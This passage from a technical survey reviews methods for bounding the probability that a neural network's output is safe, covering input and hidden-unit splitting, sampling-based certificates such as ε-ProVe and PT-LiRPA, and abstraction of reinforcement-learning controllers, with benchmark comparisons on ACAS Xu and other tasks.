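As with any division into cells, the bounds are sound because the cells don't overlap and valid output bounds ensure that every settled cell is correctly classified as safe or unsafe. In practice, rounding errors in adding up the probabilities could still make the bounds unsound. Boetius and colleagues don't account for these errors, although they say the method could be extended to do so.

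Completeness takes more. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if three conditions hold:

- the bounds on the output close in on a single value as a cell shrinks to a point;
- the splitting rule gets round to every dimension eventually;
- the selection rule gets round to every cell of positive probability eventually.

CROWN meets the first condition even though its bounds are occasionally looser, because they always lie within those of a cruder method whose error shrinks in proportion to the cell's size. Always choosing the most probable cells meets the third condition, because repeated splitting lowers the probability of the cells ahead of any given cell until that cell is chosen.

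BaBSB fails the second condition because it could keep splitting dimensions that look promising and never split one that matters, so the proof doesn't cover the rule that works best in practice. Using LongestEdge at every tenth level of splitting and BaBSB at the others restores the guarantee. This mixture also solved all 18 cases but took slightly longer on each.

Bounds that converge can still fail to prove a true requirement. In the example with the threshold at 0.3, suppose at least 70% of outputs must be safe. This requirement holds, but repeated halving never proves it, because the lower bound approaches 0.7 without reaching it. The completeness theorem excludes such ties, as well as networks whose output lies exactly on the safety threshold with positive probability. A ReLU network can do this because its output can be constant over a whole region. In both cases, requiring a tiny margin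 above the threshold avoids the tie.

### Speed on fairness and collision avoidance

On the 14 FairSquare cases that both programs solved, Boetius and colleagues report a median runtime of 4 seconds for their program and 44 seconds for FairSquare, with maximums of 17 and 657 seconds. They ran both on the same machine, so the comparison is fair.

The benchmark also shows how much a certificate depends on the distribution. FairSquare's distributions give some probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. The program certified all 18 cases as fair under these distributions. When Boetius and colleagues cut the distributions off at realistic values, three of the cases were unfair. A fourth, which had taken 56 seconds, didn't finish in 15 minutes. They suggest that the realistic distribution gives more probability to a region that had little before, and that the boundary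 between approval and rejection is intricate there.

A harder test is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 hidden units, and each network chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. SpaceScanner's developers had taken 25 inputs to one network, varied two of the five input variables by up to 5% of their range, and calculated how likely the network was to choose each of the five options. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment, stopping when the bounds on the probability were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Their method took a mean of 21 seconds over the 125 problems, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209, compared with a reported mean of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

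The ratio of nearly 100 is only a rough guide to the relative speed. SpaceScanner's code isn't public, so the 33 minutes come from its developers' publication. They used a more powerful computer, so the gap would probably be larger on equal hardware. But the two sets of 25 inputs also differed, because Boetius and colleagues had to draw theirs at random, and running time varies a lot from one input to the next.

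They also measured how often three of the networks break a safety requirement when the inputs are drawn uniformly from a region. The requirement is that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score of the five options. The exact rates come from another program, ProVe_SLR, which keeps splitting the region until it has the exact answer. The running times given for ProVe_SLR are the ones its developers published.

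| Network | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.96–1.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.03–0.51% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.90–2.66% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Ten seconds is enough to show that network 4,3 fails on less than 3% of these inputs. Other requirements are much harder, and for two of them the bounds after an hour were still 0 to 30% and 0 to 15%.

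### How undecided cells multiply

The example with one input never had more than one undecided cell, because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs was a single point. Now suppose there are two inputs, x and y, uniform on the unit square, and the output is safe when x + y is above 1. Halving both sides gives four smaller squares. The boundary runs diagonally through two of them, which stay undecided, and the other two are settled (ignoring single corner points, which have zero probability). Each undecided square splits in the same way. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ undecided squares with a total probability of 1/2ᵏ, so each halving of the gap doubles the number of undecided cells.

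The same happens with more inputs, only faster. If the program has halved every side of a box with d inputs k times, a flat boundary parallel to one side crosses 2 to the power k(d − 1) cells, and a slanted one usually crosses more. For a gap of 1/128, a little under 1%, k is 7:

| Inputs | Undecided cells at a gap of 1/128 | Growth each time the gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 128 | 2 times |
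| 3 | 16,384 | 4 times |
| 5 | 268 million | 16 times |
| 9 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 256 times |

At a million cells a second, a computer would take four and a half minutes to bound the cells for five inputs and over 2,000 years for nine.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so their measured times can be compared with this estimate. On network 4,3, the gap was 2.74 percentage points after 10 seconds and 0.62 after an hour, so it shrank by a factor of 4.4 while the running time grew by a factor of 360. A flat boundary in five dimensions would need 4.4⁴, or about 375, times as many cells, which is close to the increase in running time. On the other two networks, the gap shrank more over the same period, by factors of 5.5 and 16.

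A good rule for choosing which dimension to cut can sometimes avoid the growth. If the output depends only on the first input, the boundary is parallel to the other sides, and a program that cuts only that input always leaves one undecided cell, however many inputs there are. LongestEdge would cut all the sides in turn and produce the numbers in the table. When the boundary slants across all the dimensions, no rule for cutting boxes avoids the growth, because long thin boxes fit a slanted boundary no better than cubes do.

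Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data to test how well their program handles more inputs. The networks have ten hidden units and predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the program checks whether the networks treat men and women alike. All the variables are discrete, so one could also run the network on every possible person.

| Input variables | Possible people | Time |
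|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over an hour |

Checking every possible person individually was faster than the program for up to three variables and slower after that. From the fourth variable on, each added variable roughly doubled the program's running time, until it failed to finish with eight. The running time grew much more slowly than the number of possible people because the program can decide the result for many people at once by checking a single cell.

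### What #P-completeness implies

According to Boetius and colleagues, Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that computing the probability is #P-complete for uniform inputs. This makes it one of the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems. A fast algorithm for it, with or without splitting, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and nobody knows of one. The general problem is also #P-hard because it includes uniform inputs as a special case.

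This makes it unlikely that any splitting rule is fast on every network, but the theorem concerns the exact probability for the worst possible network. An engineer usually wants to know whether the probability is below some limit, and the ACAS Xu results show that this can be determined from bounds long before an exact count is finished. Sampling programs such as ε-ProVe are often faster still, but they provide a stated level of confidence rather than certainty.

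The theorem also doesn't show what makes a particular network hard to verify. On MiniACSIncome with four variables, Boetius and colleagues needed about as long for a network with 10,000 hidden units as for one with 10. The program has to follow the network's decision boundary, which can be simple even in a large network. They caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have had a more complex boundary.

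### Splitting on hidden units

Splitting inputs one at a time is impractical for an image with 784 pixels, because halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds on the output, and halving the range of every pixel once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. Programs that verify networks without computing probabilities often split on a hidden unit instead, treating negative inputs to its ReLU separately from nonnegative ones. The ReLU is linear in each case, so CROWN no longer has to approximate it.

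Boetius and colleagues considered this kind of splitting for probabilities but noted that the resulting regions are not boxes, so their probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) still adopted it in *BaB-prob*.

Suppose a network has 100 inputs and a single hidden unit. The unit computes the sum s of the inputs, and the network outputs 1 − ReLU(s), which is safe when positive. Let the inputs be independent and normally distributed, with variances such that s has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With probability 0.5, s is negative and the output is 1, which is safe. Otherwise the output is 1 − s, which is safe when s is below 1, and s lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341. Splitting once, at s = 0, therefore gives a safe probability of 0.5 + 0.341 = 0.841. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is slanted across 100 dimensions, so boxes would approximate it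 very poorly.

In a network with several layers, the sign of a hidden unit's input is harder to determine because it depends on earlier ReLUs. As long as CROWN has to approximate some of those ReLUs, it only bounds the unit's input between two linear functions. For some network inputs, the lower function is negative and the upper one isn't, so the bounds don't determine which side of the split those inputs belong to. To get a lower bound on the probability of a safe output in one branch of the split, Wang and Tsiotras count only the network inputs that certainly belong to the branch and certainly give a safe output. For the upper bound, they count all the inputs that might do both. The program always works next on the branch with the largest gap between its two probability bounds.

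They define a hidden unit's uncertainty level as the probability that a network input leaves the unit's sign unclear in this way. Splitting on a unit with a high uncertainty level tends to leave a wide gap in both branches. Units in the first layer have an uncertainty level of 0, because their inputs are exact linear functions of the network's inputs.

Wang and Tsiotras derive two splitting rules from this. The ordered rule keeps the uncertainty level at 0 for every split by finishing each layer, starting with the first, before moving to the next. The ranked rule estimates how much splitting on each unit would improve the bound on the network's output, then picks the best unit whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. Allowing this small uncertainty makes more useful splits available.

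Their proof of completeness is simpler than the one for input splitting. A network has finitely many hidden units, so the splitting must end. Once the program has fixed every unit's sign, the network is linear in each branch and the two bounds coincide. Finishing in finitely many steps is a stronger result than convergence, but the number of steps may be very large, since 300 hidden units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs.

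For the main experiments, Wang and Tsiotras used networks that classify MNIST images (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs). They added Gaussian noise to an image and checked whether, with a probability of at least 95%, the network would still score the right label above one particular wrong label. They also adapted benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for network verifiers. The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within 120 seconds. PROVEN, an older program, uses linear bounds without splitting, and "input splitting" is the program of Boetius and colleagues.

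| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | Hidden units, ordered | Hidden units, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safenlp (text) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
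| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

(The two convolutional networks have 32 channels per layer.)

Input splitting did best on linearizenn and ACAS Xu, which have few inputs (four and five). On ACAS Xu it settled almost twice as many problems as either rule for splitting hidden units, plausibly because the networks have 300 hidden units but only five inputs. On the image problems it did no better than PROVEN and often did worse. Of the two hidden-unit rules, the ordered rule, which finishes one layer before starting the next, was better on ordinary layered networks. It takes too long on convolutional networks, whose layers can contain tens of thousands of units, and there the ranked rule needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

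Input splitting may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it is designed for large batches and Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four or eight cells at a time in most tests. Larger batches would hardly change the outcome with 784 inputs, but they could make a difference on the benchmark with 30.

A more serious limitation is that these certificates are statistical. The proofs assume exact probabilities, but in the experiments Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples because exact computation was too slow for high-dimensional Gaussian noise. They calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they settled, but that calculation itself uses estimated probabilities. It also treats the final check as the only one, although the program checks after every split and stops when a check succeeds, so the real confidence may be somewhat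 lower. The obstacle that Boetius and colleagues pointed out remains, and this method avoids it by giving up certainty.

### Placing the cuts with samples

The methods that cut boxes in half do so regardless of where the boundary between successes and failures is. Li and colleagues instead cut between the two, applying Moore and Atkeson's idea to neural networks. They use random samples to choose the cuts and CROWN to check the resulting cells, which they call probabilistic hulls.

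Their program takes the most probable undecided cell and runs the network on sample points inside it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, the boundary must pass through the cell. The program then draws more points and tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the safety threshold, so that most of the remaining samples are near the boundary. Next it fits a regression tree to them, which predicts a number through a series of tests such as "is the third input below 0.7?" Each test is a cut through the cell. The fitting procedure chooses cuts that group similar outputs together, with a penalty against thin slices. The resulting pieces become the new cells, and the program uses CROWN to classify each as safe, unsafe or still undecided.

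In the example with the threshold at 0.3, samples might lead to a first cut at 0.305 and a second at 0.29. The piece above 0.305 is safe and the piece below 0.29 is unsafe, so the probability of a safe output is between 0.695 and 0.71. Six rounds of halving leave a slightly wider gap between the bounds. Misleading samples lead to poor cuts, but the bounds stay valid because CROWN still checks every cell.

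Li and colleagues tested this on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs and the requirement that the network not advise "clear of conflict". The new program left final gaps of 0.015 to 0.076 and took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network exactly, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took 145 to 747 seconds. The new program had the smaller gap on all nine networks.

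Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6 and used the best one for all nine networks. Their best result was also on network 1-6, where their gap was about a quarter of ProbStar's. On networks 3-1 and 3-7, their gap was only about 12% smaller than ProbStar's.

They also compared their method with ordinary branch and bound, which did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours. They attribute this baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but it always cuts the longest side. That rule, LongestEdge, solved only 8 of the 18 FairSquare cases. The comparison is good evidence that using samples to choose cuts works better than LongestEdge, but whether it works better than BaBSB is an open question.

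In another experiment, which gave each method 30 minutes, the same baseline did finish some problems. The networks in this experiment imitate ACAS Xu but use tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. ProbStar can't handle them, and the completeness proof for splitting on hidden units doesn't cover them, but splitting inputs still works.

| Network | Gap, cuts from samples | Time | Gap, longest side | Time |
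|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | 0.014 | 68 s | 0.016 | 1,413 s |
| 4-1 | 0.014 | 60 s | 0.016 | 1,020 s |
| 1-6 | 0.018 | 264 s | 0.060 | 1,800 s (limit) |
| 5-3 | 0.018 | 303 s | 0.111 | 1,800 s (limit) |
| 3-6 | 0.068 | 1,189 s | 0.226 | 1,800 s (limit) |

On the two easiest networks, the methods ended up with almost the same gap, and better cuts saved about 95% of the time.

Better cuts reduce the number of undecided cells, but that number still grows. In the ACAS Xu tests, the program stopped splitting a cell once its probability fell below 1 in 100,000. The gap of 0.076 on network 3-7 therefore means that at least 7,600 cells were still undecided when the program finished. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. They also found that a cell the boundary barely crosses can need many splits before most of it is decided.

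Their other test used a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. They checked two networks against two requirements each and stopped splitting a cell once its probability fell to 1 in 1,000. The gaps between the bounds were 0.08, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.65, compared with 0.36, 0.55, 0.83 and 0.72 for ProbStar. Bounds that are 0.65 apart give almost no information about whether the controller is safe.

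## 2019 to 2026: Certifying regions from samples with a stated confidence

Li and colleagues use samples only to choose where to cut, and CROWN still checks every cell. A verifier can also use samples for the check itself, by running the network on random points of a cell and accepting the cell if every output is safe. This check needs no bounds on the output, so a cell is never inconclusive because of loose bounds. The sampled outputs always lie within the true range, so if they fall on both sides of the limit, the cell contains both safe and unsafe points. However, an accepted cell may contain unsafe points that were not sampled.

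### Listing every safe region

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues apply this idea in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* to a task they call AllDNN-Verification, which is to list all the parts of an input domain where a network meets a given requirement. An engineer who wants to retrain the network on its unsafe inputs has to know where they are, and can't learn that from a failure probability.

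Computing an exact list is infeasible for most networks. Adding up the volumes of the listed regions would give the exact failure probability, so making the list is at least as hard as computing that probability, which is #P-hard. Even on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, exact counting took more than three hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore compute an approximate list of boxes whose sides are at least ε long.

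Their program, ε-ProVe, works like this:

1. Take a box, starting with the whole domain, and draw n points from it uniformly at random.
2. Run the network on them and note the lowest and highest output, with safe outputs counted as 0 or more.
3. If the lowest output is at least 0, put the box on the safe list. If the highest is below 0, put it on the unsafe list.
4. Otherwise cut the box in two and go back to step 1, with fresh points for each piece.
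5. Stop at the minimum size, and leave any undecided boxes off the safe list.

### How many samples a box needs

The number of points follows from the same reasoning as the 459 draws that put a failure probability below 1%. If more than a fraction u of a box is unsafe, n independent points are all safe with probability below (1 − u)ⁿ. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting the box below δ, choose

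n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − u).

For u = 0.5% and δ = 0.1%, the number of points must be at least 6.908 / 0.005013 = 1,378.1, so 1,379 points are enough. Halving u roughly doubles that number.

This covers one box. The samples are independent, so for all m boxes to be right with probability α, each has to be right with probability α^(1/m). The formula becomes n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln(1 − u), which gives 3,216 points per box for 10,000 boxes at 99.9% confidence. The experiments used 3,500.

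Strictly, m should count every box tested, because the program could have wrongly accepted any of them, including those it went on to split. Marzari and colleagues count only the boxes on the final lists. This makes little difference to n, which grows with the logarithm of m. They searched to a depth of 18 cuts, and about 4,000 points per box would be enough even if m counted every box such a search could test.

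With probability at least 99.9%, every box on the safe list is at least 99.5% safe by volume, but any of them may still contain unsafe points. For example, if a network has one input and its output is safe only when that input is above 0.5005, the box [0.5, 1] is 0.1% unsafe, and 1,379 samples would miss the unsafe part about one time in four. Accepting that box is consistent with the guarantee because less than 0.5% of it is unsafe. The guarantee also covers only volume, so it offers little assurance when real inputs cluster in the unsafe part.

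The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much of the safe volume the list covers. If the safe area divides into boxes with sides at least k times ε, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, which is 59% for k = 20 and five inputs. The proof requires u to be smaller than the smallest box's share of the domain, which is about 4 in a million after 18 halvings. The experiments used u = 0.5%, so the proof does not apply to them, and the evidence for good coverage comes from the measured results.

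### What ε-ProVe certified

Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, gives the full results. The actual safe shares below are exact for the two-input networks and estimated from a million samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Share certified | Actual safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
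| Small test network 2_68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 4,3 | 5 | 2,395 | 97.38% | 98.56% | 18.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 4,9 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4.3 s |
| ACAS Xu 5,8 | 5 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 97.74% | 27.5 s |

On average, the certified share was 1.27% below the actual share. Marzari also ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes for network 2_68. It found unsafe points in two boxes, making up 0.03% of one and 0.05% of the other, both below the permitted 0.5%.

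Sampling helps less than one might expect in bounding the failure probability itself. On ACAS Xu network 4,3, ε-ProVe's list of boxes leaves out 2.62% of the domain and may include another 0.49% that is unsafe, so at most 3.1% is unsafe, at the stated confidence. Boetius and colleagues proved a limit of 2.92% for the same network and requirement in 10 seconds, and their limit holds with certainty. Their 10-second limit was also lower on network 5,8 (4.13% against 5.3%). On network 4,9, ε-ProVe's limit was lower, at 0.9% in 4.3 seconds against 1.55% after a minute. These times come from different computers. If a confidence level is enough, one can bound the probability directly from samples without the boxes, since running a million samples took about half a second.

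The samples also help choose the cuts. Marzari compared five splitting rules, and on ACAS Xu network 2,1 the two that cut a random dimension needed over 20,000 boxes to certify about 80% of the domain. Cutting the longest side at the median safe sample certified 97.3% with 3,540 boxes. The most effective rule makes the cut that best separates safe samples from unsafe ones, much as Moore and Atkeson had suggested, and certified 97.5% with 2,462 boxes. On a navigation network with 22 inputs, though, it did barely better than cutting the longest side.

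Thousands of small boxes are hard to use and sometimes to store. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, report that ε-ProVe had memory problems on an aerospace control task after listing 4,929 boxes that covered 85% of the target region. Their replacement, RF-ProVe, fits many shallow decision trees to 20,000 sample points, keeps the leaves that contain only safe samples and tests each of these leaves with new points. It covered 90% of the region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP, which proves that its boxes are safe, covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds.

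Using the new points reduced the share of the listed volume that was wrong from 3.4% to 0.3%. But RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, and the program skips the test for leaves that already contain enough safe training points. The sample-size calculation doesn't cover those leaves, because the same training points determined their edges.

### Sampled ranges for hidden units

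*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, a method that combines samples with linear bounds. It aims to show, with a stated confidence, that every input in a box is safe. This guarantee is for users who need more than a box that is 99.5% safe.

CROWN needs a range for each hidden unit's input x to draw the lines that enclose the ReLU. Proved ranges are too wide, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random inputs and uses the lowest and highest values of x observed at each unit. If the proved range is −3 to 2, CROWN's upper line is 0.4x + 1.2. If the samples only range from −1 to 2, the line becomes (2x + 2)/3, which lowers the bound at x = 0 from 1.2 to 0.67. But if some rare input gives x = −2, the new line is at −0.67,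 below the ReLU's output of 0, so the bound is false.

Marzari and colleagues compare output bounds for a network with two inputs and four hidden units, whose true output range is −33 to 18.9. Interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and CROWN with ranges estimated from 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2.

Their simplest guarantee uses the same calculation as ε-ProVe, with the tolerated fraction divided among the hidden units. For 300 units, it takes about 618,000 samples per unit to guarantee the output bound on all but 0.5% of the region with an overall confidence of 99%.

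### The inputs that samples miss

A box with 0.5% of a region's volume has sides 35% as long as the region's when there are five inputs, and 79% as long when there are 22. The inputs in that 0.5% may also be the ones that matter most, since an attacker looks for them and a controller may keep returning to them. Marzari and colleagues also point out that their guarantee limits how many inputs break a bound, but not by how much they break it.

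One of their two answers assumes a limit on how fast a unit's value can change as the input changes, so that a sample close enough to the true minimum bounds the error. Getting a sample that close becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. To get one within 0.1 of a given interior point of a region with sides of length 1, with 99% confidence, takes about 87,000 samples with five inputs and 18 billion with ten.

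PT-LiRPA uses extreme value theory to estimate, from the spacing of the most extreme samples, how much further the values go. In the simplest case, where values are spread evenly near the end of the range, the true minimum is below the lowest sample by at most (1 − p)/p times the gap between the two lowest samples, with probability 1 − p. If those samples are −1.000 and −0.999 and p is 0.01, the range has to extend down to −1.099. PT-LiRPA widens both ends of every range like this, and the guarantee then covers every input in the region.

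This answers only part of the objection. The theory assumes that the values thin out regularly towards the end of the range. If no sample hits a narrow pocket of extreme values, the pocket can't be detected from the spacing of the sampled values. Marzari also acknowledges that there is no formula for the number of samples needed. In the small example above, applying the widening directly to the output gave an upper limit of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.89. Marzari and colleagues cite this as a reason to combine samples with linear bounds.

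The stated confidence is also a problem. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 2,000 range ends, so an overall confidence of 99% requires p to be at most 1 in 200,000. Marzari and colleagues measured an average widening of 8% to 10% of the most extreme sampled value, but they did so at p = 0.01, which gives 99% confidence for a single end. The widening grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so it would be about 2,000 times larger at the smaller p. Bounds as tight as the ones they report therefore seem unlikely to hold with the 99% confidence they state for whole networks.

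### Comparison with PROVEN and randomized smoothing

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, published at a conference in 2019, get a probability from linear bounds without drawing any samples. They assume that random noise with a known distribution disturbs an image. CROWN supplies a linear function of the pixels that is never above the network's margin for the right label. The label is therefore safe at least as often as this linear function is positive, and for many distributions there is a formula for that. If the noise on each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ε, the probability is at least

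1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖²)),

where μ, which must be positive, is the function's value at the undisturbed image and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared weights.

With 100 pixels weighted 0.1 each and μ = 1, the function stays positive only for ε up to 0.1 if all the noise acts in the same direction. If the noise is independent across pixels, it mostly cancels out, and the function stays positive with 99.99% probability for ε up to 0.23. The gain on real networks is smaller because CROWN's bounds get looser as ε grows. Weng and colleagues report a 76% larger ε on a two-layer network for handwritten digits and 11% on a seven-layer network for colour photographs.

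Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, adds random noise to the input many times and certifies the resulting smoothed classifier, not the original network. Marzari and colleagues compared the average ε that each method certified on ten images per network:

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
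| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA has the largest ε on four of these five networks, but its values aren't directly comparable with PROVEN's. PROVEN's ε comes with a proof that at least 99.99% of randomly disturbed images keep their label, whereas PT-LiRPA's comes with a claim that every disturbed image does, which may be false. Marzari and colleagues also copied PROVEN's figures from its publication, where CROWN's results differ from those in the table. On the two-layer network, PROVEN improved on its CROWN baseline by 76% and PT-LiRPA improved on its own baseline by 56%, so PROVEN gained more even though the two tie in the table. On the deeper networks, PT-LiRPA's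 gain was much larger by this measure too.

### Eight problems that an exact verifier left open

PT-LiRPA can also supply the ranges inside a branch-and-bound verifier, where tighter bounds mean fewer splits. Marzari and colleagues built it into α,β-CROWN, a leading exact verifier, and ran the verifier with and without it on problems from VNN-COMP 2022 and 2023.

| Benchmark | Problems | Left open by α,β-CROWN | Left open with PT-LiRPA | Total time, α,β-CROWN | Total time with PT-LiRPA |
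|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one requirement | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| TLL networks, two inputs | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, bias field | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight open problems as safe. On the other 165, its totals of safe and unsafe answers match those of the exact verifier, which is good evidence that false answers are uncommon on problems like these. It is weaker evidence about the eight, which are the hard cases and for which the experiment has no exact answers. Ranges that are too narrow also make the program more likely to answer "safe", whether or not that is true. Marzari and colleagues attach 99% confidence to each answer, but that figure allows for errors in only one set of ranges, and the program draws a new set for every piece it splits off.

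## 2020 to 2025: Refining abstract models of policies learned by reinforcement

When a network acts repeatedly, a loose bound in one cell loosens the bounds of every cell that leads to it. A program must determine which action the network takes in each cell, where that action leads, and how likely the system is to fail from there, instead of just adding up the probabilities of the safe cells.

Bacci and Parker did this in 2020 for controllers with faulty hardware. Their policy always picks the same action in the same state, and their environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from a fault model. This model gives the probability of each possible outcome when the controller orders an action. For example, the action may "stick" and happen twice.

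A program can compute the failure probability exactly for a single starting state, because each step has only a few outcomes. With two outcomes per step, there are 128 possible runs of seven steps. A region is harder to handle because it contains infinitely many starting states.

### Following boxes instead of points

Bacci and Parker's program, MOSAIC, first determines which actions the network picks in each starting box. For each action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks that action and positive where it doesn't. It then bounds this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box across its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

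This is a variant of branch and bound, which usually searches for the minimum of a function and discards every piece that can't contain it. MOSAIC can't discard any pieces, because it must determine the action at every point. It stops at a set precision and must treat any piece still undecided as one where the network may take either action, since the final bound would otherwise be invalid.

Once the program has determined the action for a piece, it applies each outcome in the fault model to the whole piece. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a new box that contains every possible next state. The program repeats this process for the new boxes until it reaches the required number of steps, k. Boxes that touch the failure set count as failures, and the program doesn't continue from them.

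These boxes don't form a fixed grid, so the analysis doesn't have to assume the worst landing cell. On a grid of metre-wide cells, the robot near the edge had a bound of 1, which is useless. If its starting cell, from one to two metres, moves with the robot instead, the cell first reaches past the edge after three steps back, when it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. The bound is then at most 1 in 729 for any number of steps, as it was with half-metre cells. However, every step can create new boxes, whereas a grid keeps the same cells throughout.

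### Why the model gives an upper bound

The result is a Markov decision process in which each box offers one choice for each of its pieces. For each box, the program computes the highest failure probability that any way of making these choices can produce. Bacci and Parker prove that this value is an upper bound on the failure probability from every starting state in the box.

The proof compares the real system with the model under one way of choosing, which always takes the piece that contains the real state. With no steps left, the model's failure probability is at least the real one, because a box counts as a failure if any of its points does. With more steps left, the same faults have the same probabilities in the model and the real system, and each new box contains the real next state, so if the bound holds for k − 1 steps, it holds for k. The highest failure probability over all ways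 of choosing is at least as high as the probability under this one.

Suppose a cart on a track fails if it ends a step more than 1.5 metres from the centre. The controller pushes it one metre right from negative positions and one metre left from all others. With probability 0.2 the action sticks, and the cart moves two metres instead. The cart starts somewhere in [0, 1] and has to survive two steps.

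A normal first action takes this box to [−1, 0], and a sticky one takes it to [−2, −1], which counts as a failure because it overlaps the failure set. From [−1, 0], a second action that sticks can also end in failure, so the bound on the failure probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

No starting point has a failure probability that high. If the cart starts below 0.5, it fails when the first action sticks, but after a normal first action the second can't cause a failure. If it starts above 0.5, only the second action can cause a failure. The true probabilities are 0.2 for the lower half and 0.16 for the upper half. The model added the two together, although no single starting point can fail in both ways. Halving the starting box separates the two cases and gives exactly the true probability for each half.

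### Splitting only the starting regions

MOSAIC's refinement works in the same way. The user sets a maximum acceptable failure probability. The program splits every starting box whose bound exceeds this maximum, rebuilds the part of the model that follows from the pieces, and computes a bound for each piece. It stops when no starting box has a bound above the maximum or when the boxes reach a minimum size.

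With a threshold of 0.18, the cart's whole starting box is inconclusive at first. One split certifies the upper half. The bound for the lower half stays at 0.2, which is its true failure probability, so splitting it further can't help. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, so it can't distinguish a region that is too dangerous from one whose upper bound is still loose, and it keeps splitting both until they reach the minimum size. Bacci and Parker propose computing lower bounds in future work, partly to guide refinement.

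Unlike Munos and Moore's influence measure, this rule doesn't identify which later cell made the bound loose. That would be a serious weakness on a fixed grid, but here the successors are images of the starting box, so they generally shrink when it does. However, each split requires rebuilding k steps of the model for both halves, even if only one box at the fifth step made the bound loose.

### Seven steps of a pendulum

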